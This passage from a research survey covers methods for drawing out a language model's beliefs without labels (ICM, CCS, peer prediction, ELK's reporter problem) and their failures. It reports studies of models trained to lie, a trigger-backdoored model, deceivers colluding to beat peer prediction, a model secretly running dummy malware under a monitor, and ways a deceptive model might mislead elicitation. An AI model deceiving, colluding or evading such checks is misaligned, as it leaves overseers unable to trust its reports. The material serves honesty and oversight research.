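P = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

For each claim xᵢ, the model assigns a probability to the label yᵢ, given all the other claims and their labels. P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is at most zero, and values closer to zero are better.

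Mutual predictability has an easy false solution. If every claim carries the label "True", the model soon catches on and predicts "True" with great confidence. ICM therefore also counts contradictions, using a rule that someone has written in advance, such as that two different answers to one sum can't both be right. The full score is

U = α·P − I

where I is the number of contradictions and α sets how much predictability matters relative to them.

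Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. There are 16 ways to label them, but a comparison and its reverse must get opposite labels, which leaves four. Of those, the model can best predict the labelling that favours honesty and correct code, because both labels follow from one idea of harmlessness. The opposite labelling is equally consistent, but the model assigns it a lower probability because it has learned what "True" and "harmless" mean. ICM therefore avoids the problem CCS has in telling the true group from the false one.

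The choice of α can change which labels are selected. Suppose four claims have two candidate labellings, one free of contradictions and one that marks both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The formula counts that pair once in each order, so I = 2 for the second labelling.

| Labelling | P | I | U at α = 1 | U at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 | −12 |
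| Contradictory | −0.8 | 2 | −2.8 | −10 |

The consistent labelling scores higher at α = 1, the two tie at α = 5, and the contradictory one scores higher at α = 10. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30, so the contradictory labelling would score higher at any of their settings. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, and they added a separate step to repair them. Whenever two labels clash, the program tries every consistent way of labelling the two claims and picks the one that scores best.

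Nobody can check every labelling of a realistic dataset, since even 100 claims have about 10³⁰. ICM instead uses a search modelled on annealing, the slow cooling of metal:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
2. Pick a claim, which may already have a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. Repair any contradictions this causes, and compute the new score.
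4. Keep the change if the score went up. If it went down by d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T).
5. Lower the temperature T slightly and return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early keeps the search from settling on the first passable labelling. T starts at 10 and falls as the logarithm of the number of steps grows. At the start, the search accepts 61% of changes that lower the score by 5 points, and after 1,000 steps it accepts about 2%. The search can also undo early mistakes because it can return to claims it has already labelled. When the researchers deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

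### How well ICM's labels work

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 base models on the labels that ICM found and compared them with models trained on other labels. The TruthfulQA task is to judge whether an answer is correct, and the GSM8K task is to judge whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. The Alpaca task is to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The author gender task is the blog-post task from the first section, on which people scored 60%.

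| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) | 67.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label for each pair) | 53.0% |
| Author gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct answers) | not reported |

With no examples in the prompt, the base models scored about 60% on TruthfulQA and close to chance on GSM8K and Alpaca. Training on labels from GPT-4o, a much more heavily trained commercial model, did worse than ICM on all four tasks. The Alpaca result is weak evidence about truth, because its "correct" labels are the majority vote of four people. It does show that a model's own judgment of which replies are good can match a group's judgment better than one member's does.

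One control experiment gives evidence about whether ICM finds what a model believes or only what is correct. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some of the correct labels until their accuracy matched that of ICM's labels. Models prompted with ICM's labels did substantially better than models prompted with the randomly corrupted ones. The researchers suspect this is because ICM's mistakes are consistent with the model's own understanding, so the labels remain coherent as a set, while random mistakes make them incoherent. If so, many of ICM's errors reflect what the model believes.

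The researchers also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave the base model 5,000 pairs of replies, each with the statement that one reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. After ICM labeled the pairs, they trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

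A stronger Anthropic reward model did the scoring, so the test shows that this reward model rated both assistants about equally. It did not rate honesty separately. Human labels also seem to have become more useful relative to ICM as the base model improved. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe an earlier version of the experiment with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the ICM assistant beat its human-supervised counterpart. With Sonnet and 5,000 labels, the human-supervised reward model was more accurate than the ICM one. Most of its lead came from hard questions on which nearly every other reward model scored near chance.

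### Simpler methods do much of the work

In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM mattered. They ran simpler methods on the same datasets and measured how far each one closed the gap between a model with no labels and a model with correct labels. If those models score 50% and 70%, a method that scores 60% closes half the gap.

| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
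|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Reusing the model's own predictions, with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The random labels are half "True" and half "False" and contain no information about the answers. They help by showing the model the kind of task and the form of the reply. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label raised the model's score to within a point of its score with correctly labeled examples. The content of the labels did matter on GSM8K, where the score plateaued at about 61% with random labels but reached 68% with correct ones.

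Bootstrapping, or reusing the model's predictions, closed most of the remaining gap. The model labels a batch of claims, and each batch's labels become the examples in the prompt for the next. This procedure doesn't calculate mutual predictability, but it tends to raise it, because each new label is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability given earlier labels. So the experiment is stronger evidence against ICM's elaborate search than against its goal of finding mutually predictable labels.

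The same post gives a reason to discount the TruthfulQA result. The stated rule was that two different answers can't both be true. But according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the program grouped the answers to each question by whether they were correct, and required every answer in a group to get the same label. One question asks for the biggest European city that isn't a national capital, and the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. A model that is sure about Rome and unsure about Saint Petersburg learns from the grouping that both have the same label, which is information from the answer key. The grouping probably doesn't explain most of the result, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA was only moderately lower with no consistency rule.

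Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the program had finished 256 examples. On author gender, it peaked at about 65%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would require an answer key, and the method is meant for cases where nobody has one.

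The simpler methods also have the advantage of needing less computation. Each step of ICM recalculates the probability of every label found so far, so labelling n examples takes at least n²/2 runs of the model, or about 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

The published results for ICM and these simpler methods don't cover cases with plenty of data and good labels. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, models trained on correct answers gained roughly ten points, while models trained on their own labels mostly gained nothing and some fell to near chance. They did not run ICM itself at this size. The gap is probably because 30,000 correct answers teach a model new things, whereas elicitation can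 only bring out what it already knows.

### Where the information comes from

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can improve by studying its own guesses because it already has the information from pretraining, and answering questions one at a time doesn't use all of it.

In their example, a model estimates that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% split evenly between mustard and other sauces on burgers, and between ketchup and other sauces on fries. Asked about burgers alone, the model would favour mustard, at 35%, over mayonnaise, at 30%. Asked about fries alone, it would likewise favour ketchup. But only 17.5% of people choose mustard with ketchup, so mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers. ICM's score is also higher for this pair, because given mayonnaise on one food, the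 model gives mayonnaise on the other a 100% chance, while given mustard on the burger, it gives ketchup on the fries only a 50% chance.

Qiu and colleagues define coherence as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to all the answers jointly. They consider a learner with some labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They prove that favouring coherent answers gives the best guarantee of one kind, a lower bound for unlucky cases, when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produced the data. A base model is usually the closest available. They note that a method with a better bound needn't do better in practice.

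The theory links elicitation to the earlier methods for changing pretraining data. If coherence depends on what the model learned in pretraining, then filtering, tagging or contextualizing the corpus will change which answers cohere. Minority beliefs that fit together closely can prevail over a less coherent majority view, as in the mayonnaise example, and the data determines whether those beliefs are expert knowledge or a conspiracy theory. Qiu and colleagues expect most falsehoods to lose because they conflict with too much of the pretraining data, but they leave open whether that is enough to identify the truth.

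In their preliminary experiments, the researchers had a 1-billion-parameter model repeatedly redo its answers to 100 math problems in light of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 25% to 36% after 40 rounds, though the average run peaked at 46% about halfway through. When each round depended only on the one before, some runs collapsed into narrow, repetitive answers. To fix this, the researchers drew half the new answers as the original model would have given them, which they compare to a KL penalty.

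In another test, they compared coherence scores with the public ratings of eight chat models. Agreement improved as the scoring models grew, fastest when the scorers were base models, more slowly when they were models trained to reason, and slowest when they were ordinary chat models. This favours eliciting beliefs before post-training, but the ratings reflect people's preferences, which are a poor stand-in for truth.

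### Peer prediction

ICM and CCS compare one model's answers with each other, whereas peer prediction compares several models' answers to the same question. It rewards each model according to how much its answer helps predict the others' answers. Economists devised the method to get honest reports from people when nobody can check those reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

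Their method has a third party, the expert, which can be a very small model. The expert first estimates how probable model B's answer is from the question alone. It then reads model A's answer and estimates again. Model A's score is

log p(B's answer | A's answer) − log p(B's answer)

If reading A's answer raises the probability of B's answer from 10% to 40%, A scores log 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5%, A loses about 0.69. Every model takes a turn in each role and the scores are summed, without the expert ever having to decide which answer is right.

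An honest answer helps because other honest answers reflect the same facts. Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models and the expert start from the same background beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no model can expect to gain by lying while the rest are honest. If background beliefs differ, this still holds approximately with enough models and experts. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) avoids assuming shared background beliefs by scoring pairs of models over many similar questions.

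To test the method in training, the researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and had an expert model with only 135 million parameters score the answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training on direct grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge.

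Direct judges did worse than guessing at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror depends on witnesses more than a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, so good testimony helps the weak juror more and false testimony does more harm. This larger difference in effect makes the two kinds of testimony easier to tell apart.

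However, the results vary with the models and the subject. In tests that paired honest and deceptive copies of one model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions. The 44% came from a 3-billion-parameter expert scoring a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, while a half-billion-parameter expert got 80% on the same task. Peer prediction scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics, physics and biology, were almost unrelated to it in the humanities, and fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge.

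Collusion is the most serious weakness. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the method punished a lone deceiver but rewarded deceivers when there were two or more. When participants tell the same lie, each one's answer helps the expert predict the others'. A much smaller expert still favoured honesty when half the participants were deceptive. Collusion matters a great deal for building a reference model, because the participants may well be copies of one base model and are then likely to share the same flaws.

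### From labels to a reference model

Like the Scientist AI, a set of labels or a CCS probe can't serve directly as a reference model. The labels first have to be used to change how a model answers.

Wen and colleagues fine-tune the base model on its own labels, making three passes over about 2,000 examples, to produce a judge that classifies claims as true or false. In the Sonnet experiment, they used such a judge as the reward for training an assistant. Developers could freeze that assistant and use it as the reference for later training. However, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to exploit the judge's errors, which is the problem an honest reference was supposed to limit.

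A more cautious approach is to sample many answers from the base model, keep the ones the judge marks true, and fine-tune the base model on those. Suppose 70% of the base model's answers are true and the judge is right 91% of the time on true and false answers alike, roughly ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA. Then 96% of the kept answers are true. If the judge is right only 77% of the time, as on GSM8K, 89% of them are true.

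If the reward favours the false answer by 1, as in the first section, and β = 0.25, training against the original model would leave about 4% of answers true, compared with about 30% for the 96% reference and 13% for the 89% reference. These figures assume that the new model reproduces the mix of answers it was trained on. Elicited labels would help considerably in this case, but the resulting model would still usually be wrong.

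These figures measure how often the labels match an answer key. For honesty, the labels should match what the model believes, even when it is mistaken, but nobody has measured that directly. This calculation would therefore understate the honesty of a reference that reproduced the model's mistaken beliefs. None of these studies has tested an elicited model as a fixed reference during training that rewards lying.

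People still have to make several choices, starting with which question to ask. "Is this claim true?" and "Which reply is more helpful, harmless and honest?" draw out different judgements, because a reply with errors can still be preferred on the second question if it is helpful enough. The question also has to be about a concept the model has already learned well, since ICM did no better than chance at finding an arbitrary preference among poems. Wen and colleagues say that people would still have to check whether the model interprets the question as intended.

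People also choose the examples. In all the tests so far, true and false claims were roughly balanced, every claim had a definite answer, and no feature of the text stood out more than whether it was true. Canavan and colleagues found that no method did reliably well when they removed any of these advantages.

The consistency rule is usually the easiest to write, and on some tasks it matters most. Without it, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca pair the same label. The rule has to be valid for the claims it covers. "Two different answers can't both be true" holds for sums, but "Paris" and "the capital of France" are both correct answers to the question of where the Louvre is. A program that forced one of them to be false would train the model to deny something it knows.

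## When does consistency find something other than truth?

A label-free method finds something other than truth when the model represents another yes-or-no property of the claims more strongly than truth. Canavan and colleagues ran several such methods on political statements from a fact-checking site to identify which were factually correct. Nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by whether they were left-wing than by whether they were accurate, and labels like these can be just as consistent as correct ones.

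Consistency rules out many ways of labelling a set of claims, but it leaves many others. The one a method picks from those that remain depends mostly on which features are salient, meaning that the model represents them strongly.

### Any two-way split can be consistent

Burns and colleagues built CCS on the idea that few other features in a language model are consistent in the way truth is. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss, so the loss can't support that idea.

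For the proof, let h be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, and let the probe give the "Yes" text probability h and the "No" text probability 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is zero, so the confidence term is zero too.

Here h is 1 if the question mentions an animal. Each pair of numbers gives the probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

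| Question | Correct answer | Probe for truth | Probe for animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are whales fish? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is seven an even number? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Both probes have zero loss on every question, although the animal probe is right only half the time. Each of the 16 ways to divide four questions into two groups has a probe with zero loss. A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain, because swapping the two probabilities in a pair never changes the loss, whichever questions are swapped.

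The theorems show that these probes exist, but training may never find them. A CCS probe can detect a feature only if the model represents it along some direction in its activations, and most arbitrary splits have no such direction. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains why training favours the most salient of the features the model does represent this way. Suppose the two texts in each pair sit at +3 and −3 along one direction, and a speaker's opinion determines which text is at +3. Along another direction they sit at +1 and −1, and truth determines which is at +1. If both orders are equally common, the differences between paired texts are 6 or −6 for opinion, with a variance of 36, and 2 or −2 for truth, with a variance of 4. A larger gap makes it easier for the probe to give the two texts confident, opposite probabilities, which lowers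 the loss.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that finds the direction in which the differences vary most, would also pick out opinion here. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether this happens in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Label-free methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the prompts by their last word with 100% accuracy. Whether a probe did this depended only on its random starting values.

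The extra word's effect is surprising because both texts in a pair end with the same word, which should cancel out when the probe compares them. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations of features, such as "positive" together with "Banana". The combination differs between the two texts even though the word doesn't.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The researchers chose her opinion of each review at random, included it in the prompt, and then asked for the model's own. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but classified the review itself poorly. A probe trained on the correct answers worked well, so the activations still held the information that the label-free methods missed.

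This result doesn't prove that the methods found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by checking whether the "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one in Alice's opinion.

A third experiment removed that shortcut by never stating Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The prompt showed her correctly identifying the topics of other texts, except when the topic was a company. She always got those wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though the probes remained fairly accurate on other topics. PCA was much less affected.

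Laurito and colleagues later could not reproduce the company result on any of the three models they tried. When they repeated the film review test on Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion lowered the average accuracy of CCS to 56%, but only a few probes had learned to predict her opinion. So there is good evidence that distractions can make CCS miss the truth, but less evidence that it picks up a character's beliefs instead.

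### The human simulator

Consistency may also find what people would believe instead of what is true, which is a more serious problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which predates CCS, describes this problem with an imaginary vault. An AI guards a diamond by choosing complicated sequences of actions, and it can predict what the vault's camera will show after each one. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. The AI's predictions take the theft into account, but a person watching the predicted video sees a diamond on its pedestal.

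The researchers want to add a "reporter", a part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on situations that people understand well enough to label. Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator reads what the AI has computed and puts it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

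| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake video | Stolen | Safe |

Only the last row separates them, and nobody can label that row because the labellers would also believe the video. If they mislabel any of the other rows, training will favour the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

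Consistency doesn't easily separate the two either. After the hidden theft, the simulator would report that the diamond is on its pedestal, the camera is working and nobody has entered the room. All of those could be true together. Christiano and colleagues consider comparing answers across situations instead. If two plans are nearly identical, and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where people could see it, that is suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. The researchers suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They call this argument far from watertight. Staying consistent across a huge number of situations might take so much computation that answering honestly would be easier.

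They also consider favouring reporters that are simple or fast. This might work for a small model, because simulating a person's reasoning is complicated. But simulating a person doesn't get harder as the AI grows, while translation does if the AI comes to think in terms very unlike ours. For example, a model that represented a room atom by atom would need a long calculation to answer whether the room contained a diamond. A penalty on complexity could therefore favour the honest reporter in today's experiments but the simulator in a much larger model.

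The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers change more with the AI's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

Christiano and colleagues were writing about an imaginary system, but training strongly encourages language models to represent what people believe, because this helps them predict what people write. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to have features for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs is likely to be fairly consistent. Burns has argued that there would be few enough of these sets for researchers to list them and identify the model's own, but Farquhar and colleagues think there would be too many. The Scientist AI could go wrong in a similar way, by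 treating "X is true" as if it meant "careful experts say X".

The wording of the prompt also affects which beliefs a method finds. Laurito and colleagues used PCA on Mistral-7B to judge claims that included many common misconceptions, and it was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt. When the prompt presented the answers as those of a Professor Smith, who was told to research each claim and avoid popular myths, accuracy rose to 79%. It was also 79% when the prompt kept the instructions but left out the professor. Higher accuracy is better for truthfulness, but it isn't clear which prompt, if any, drew out what the model itself believed. On questions without an answer key, researchers couldn't use accuracy to choose between the prompts.

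### When the model can't know what is wanted

ICM has the opposite problem if the property that people care about isn't salient. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this by inventing a person who prefers poems that mention the sun. They had another model write pairs of poems, only one of which used the word "sun", and used ICM to label which poem in each pair was better. The prompt didn't mention the sun, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

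The researchers designed this task to be impossible, since no method could guess a secret preference from the poems alone. It is still informative because the secret preference would have produced good labels by ICM's own standard. Always choosing the poem with the sun never produces a contradiction, and a model shown enough of those choices could probably predict the rest. Nothing steered the search toward those labels at the start, so it never found them.

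Truth is much more familiar to a language model than this preference, but the same limit could apply to specialised concepts. A model might have a clear representation of what makes an argument persuasive but only a weak one of what makes it valid. A label-free method used to find valid arguments could then return persuasive ones instead.

### Tests closer to real use

Canavan and colleagues looked for these failures in data that more closely resemble real tasks. They tested CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting, mostly on Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion parameters. As a stand-in for ICM, they used bootstrapping, which needs less compute. They did not fine-tune any models on the labels, so the results don't directly cover the most successful version of ICM.

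The first group of tests added a distraction. The model saw two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one of them correct, and had to say which was better. In one version, the prompt said a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray exclamation marks and question marks to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting one in a different tense by less than 2. The researchers think a professor's view is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

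Most methods went wrong on the political statements even without an added distraction. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another, uncorrelated label for political leaning. Every method followed leaning when the prompt was about leaning, as it should, but all except combinations of PCA probes also followed leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt was about accuracy. With prompts about whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity at least about as well as explicitness. Clearly naming the desired property in the prompt therefore does not guarantee that a method will find it.

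The next tests changed the balance of correct and incorrect claims in the training data. This can matter for CCS, which removes the effect of the last word by subtracting one average from the texts that end in "True" and another from those that end in "False". If every claim in the training set is correct, all the texts in the first group are true and all those in the second are false, so the subtraction also removes the difference between true and false texts. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse at judging mathematics after training only on correct solutions. The same argument applies to training only on incorrect solutions, but after that they did as well as usual or better. This surprised the researchers, who don't explain it.

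Imbalance is normal in safety work, where nearly everything a monitor checks is harmless. To imitate this, the team used sequences of ten computer commands written mostly by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. In some of them, the model had secretly downloaded and run dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75 AUROC at ranking malicious sequences as more suspicious than safe ones. At 0.75, a malicious sequence hidden among 100 safe ones will rank as less suspicious than 25 of them on average.

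Even these scores may be slightly too high. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have gained some accuracy by recognising that model's style.

The last test measured whether the methods score questions with no factual answer differently from those with one. It mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and value claims scores in between. The researchers calculated the share of the total variance in scores that came from variance within the mathematics scores. If the mathematics and politics scores have the same average, this share is 50% when their variances are equal and 89% when the variance is 4 for mathematics and 0.5 for politics.

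No label-free method reached 60%, although some did well on the mathematics, with AUROC above 0.8. The shortfall seems to be mostly due to overconfidence, but the measure also falls if a method gives one kind of claim higher scores overall. CCS did this to some extent, separating the claims by dataset. This is less likely in real data, where the two kinds of claim wouldn't look so different.

### How far the remedies help

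Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation to remove distractions before running CCS. Their program averages the activations of the two texts in each pair. The average should show whether the pair ends in "Banana" or "Shed", but not which text is true, since every pair contains one true text and one false one. The program then groups pairs with similar averages and applies the usual normalisation within each group. All the pairs in the "Banana" group end in the same word, so the word can no longer distinguish them.

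The table shows accuracy on Mistral-7B before and after clustering, with a probe trained on correct answers for comparison.

| Test | CCS | PCA | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% → 77% | 51% → 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% → 77% | 68% → 69% | 85% |
| Common misconceptions, plain prompt | 66% → 65% | 66% → 66% | 81% |

Clustering helped a lot with random words and helped CCS with Alice. It did nothing for the third test, which had no added distraction to remove. Laurito and colleagues say it can't separate a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the mathematics problems with the professor's answer, it made no appreciable difference, perhaps because the professor gave a different number each time and so the problems didn't fall into clear groups.

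Canavan and colleagues combined many probes in the hope that at least some would track truth. They added 128 or 256 probes to a group one at a time, using either random probes or the leading directions from PCA. If a new probe disagreed with the group on more than half the examples, they reversed it first. These combinations sometimes did better than a single probe. On the political statements, only combinations of PCA probes tracked accuracy more than political leaning. But most of the probes in a group can track the same distraction as easily as truth, and the approach didn't work reliably across the tests.

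A third remedy is to add some correct answers to very easy questions. The team used questions about which of two numbers is larger. They either trained a probe on these alone, trained it on these and the CCS loss together, or used them to weight the probes in a combination. In the last version, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy questions counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

This helped most with the computer commands. A probe trained only on number comparisons scored 0.87 at spotting malicious sequences with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. The probe never used the unlabelled data, so their balance did not affect its scores. Easy answers also did not solve the problem of salient distractions, and none of the combined methods was reliable on all the tests.

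Using easy labels, such as "true" for "seven is larger than five", is a small concession for a method meant to work without labels, since nobody disputes them. But they can't rule out the human simulator, because it gives the same answers. Labels help only if they include cases where the simulator's answer differs from the truth.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a model trained to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on correct labels from conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. With an ally, the true answer is always the answer the model was supposed to give, so the labels couldn't specify which of the two the probe should learn. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. This second probe had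 about twice as many examples, and the prompt stated the number, so this is an easy case. In the vault, getting the equivalent labels would require knowing about thefts nobody can see.

### Why the failures can go unnoticed

In all these experiments, the researchers discovered the failure by comparing the labels with correct answers, but people would use label-free methods mainly where they don't have correct answers. A low loss doesn't show that a probe has found truth, because a probe for animals can have the same loss. Agreement between methods isn't much better evidence, since CCS and PCA tend to fail on the same distractions.

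Checking labels on claims that people can verify may also make the labels seem more accurate than they are. Suppose a set of labels follows expert opinion instead of truth, and experts are right about 95% of the claims that people can check but only 60% of the claims that nobody can check. The labels will score about 95% on a spot check, and no test will show that they are much less accurate on the uncheckable claims, where people need them. A reference model trained on those labels would pass the experts' mistakes on to later models.

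Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding a known distraction and checking whether the labels follow it. This test is useful because it needs no answer key, but it can catch only the distractions that someone thinks to add. A method that ignores "Banana" might still follow a professor. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data with the problems expected in real use. They warn that if people relied on such a method to catch AIs breaking the law in ways humans wouldn't notice, its weakness might stay hidden until it failed catastrophically.

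### Models that try to mislead

All of these failures can happen without deception by the model. The model represents political leaning strongly because leaning helps it predict text, and the method picks up the wrong feature by accident. A deceptive model could mislead ICM, which relies on the probabilities the model gives to labels, by giving high probabilities to labels that fit a false but coherent story. CCS might be harder to mislead because it reads activations, which may be harder to control than answers, but this isn't guaranteed. Canavan and colleagues say their work doesn't address AIs that might deliberately interfere with elicitation.

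The closest experiment is in Dingeto's *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026). The method shows a model a question with several possible answers and reads from its activations which one it seems to recognise as correct. It finds the relevant direction in the activations using questions that the model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything, although a version without labels found a similar direction. Dingeto trained one model to give wrong answers unless the prompt contained a trigger. The method identified the hidden answer about 85% of the time, compared with 30% on questions whose answers the model didn't know.

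This shows that a model's activations can reveal an answer that its writing conceals. But the training taught the model only to write wrong answers. Dingeto warns that a model trained to disguise what it recognises can defeat the method.

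## Does removing deception also remove the ability to detect it?

A model trained without deceptive text would probably still learn the concept of deception, because it can do so from almost any writing about people, but it could be worse at recognising particular tricks. Nobody appears to have tested either claim. The closest evidence is that models became worse at identifying toxic language (insults, threats and obscenity) when they were trained on less of it. Experiments that removed a scientific subject from the training data had more encouraging results, but the reason for those results may not apply to lies.

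The question matters even if the only aim is an honest reference model, because the model in training usually starts as a copy of the reference and so has the same gaps. Once it becomes an assistant, people will ask it to detect deception, for example by judging whether an email is a scam.

### Four abilities

"Detecting deception" can mean at least four things. Suppose a man selling a car says it has never been in a crash, though he knows it has.

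| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Having the concept | The model can explain why this is a lie, and why it would be a mistake if the seller didn't know about the crash |
| Recognising another's lie | Shown the seller's messages and an old repair bill, the model points out the lie |
| Having its own lies readable by a probe | When the model plays the seller, a simple classifier can tell from its activations that it is lying |
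| Anticipating a deceptive opponent | Before the seller has said anything, the model advises the buyer to get an inspection, because sellers have a reason to hide crashes |

A model could lose one of these and keep the others. People who know what a lie is still fall for scams, and a spam filter catches scams without any concept of lying. Most of the evidence below is about recognition, and none is about opponents.

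### What filtering out toxic text costs

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of the same corpus with different amounts of toxic text. A classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments gave each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The researchers removed every document that scored above a threshold, which ranged from 0.95 (only the most toxic) to 0.3. They also tried removing the least toxic documents instead.

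They tested how readily each model wrote toxic text in response to prompts likely to elicit it, and how well it identified toxic text written by others. Before each identification test, they fine-tuned the model on labelled examples from the same dataset, so these results measure how well each model could learn to recognise toxic text with such training.

The table shows the results for C4, a large collection of web pages. The last two columns give the average change relative to the unfiltered model.

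| Documents removed | Data kept | Identifying toxicity | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output and reduced the ability to identify toxicity by an average of 5%, but the loss varied widely between tests. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell from 91.1 to 90.2. On the last round of DynaHate, whose examples are meant to fool classifiers, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Liars also try to avoid being recognised, so the DynaHate result is probably the better guide to deception.

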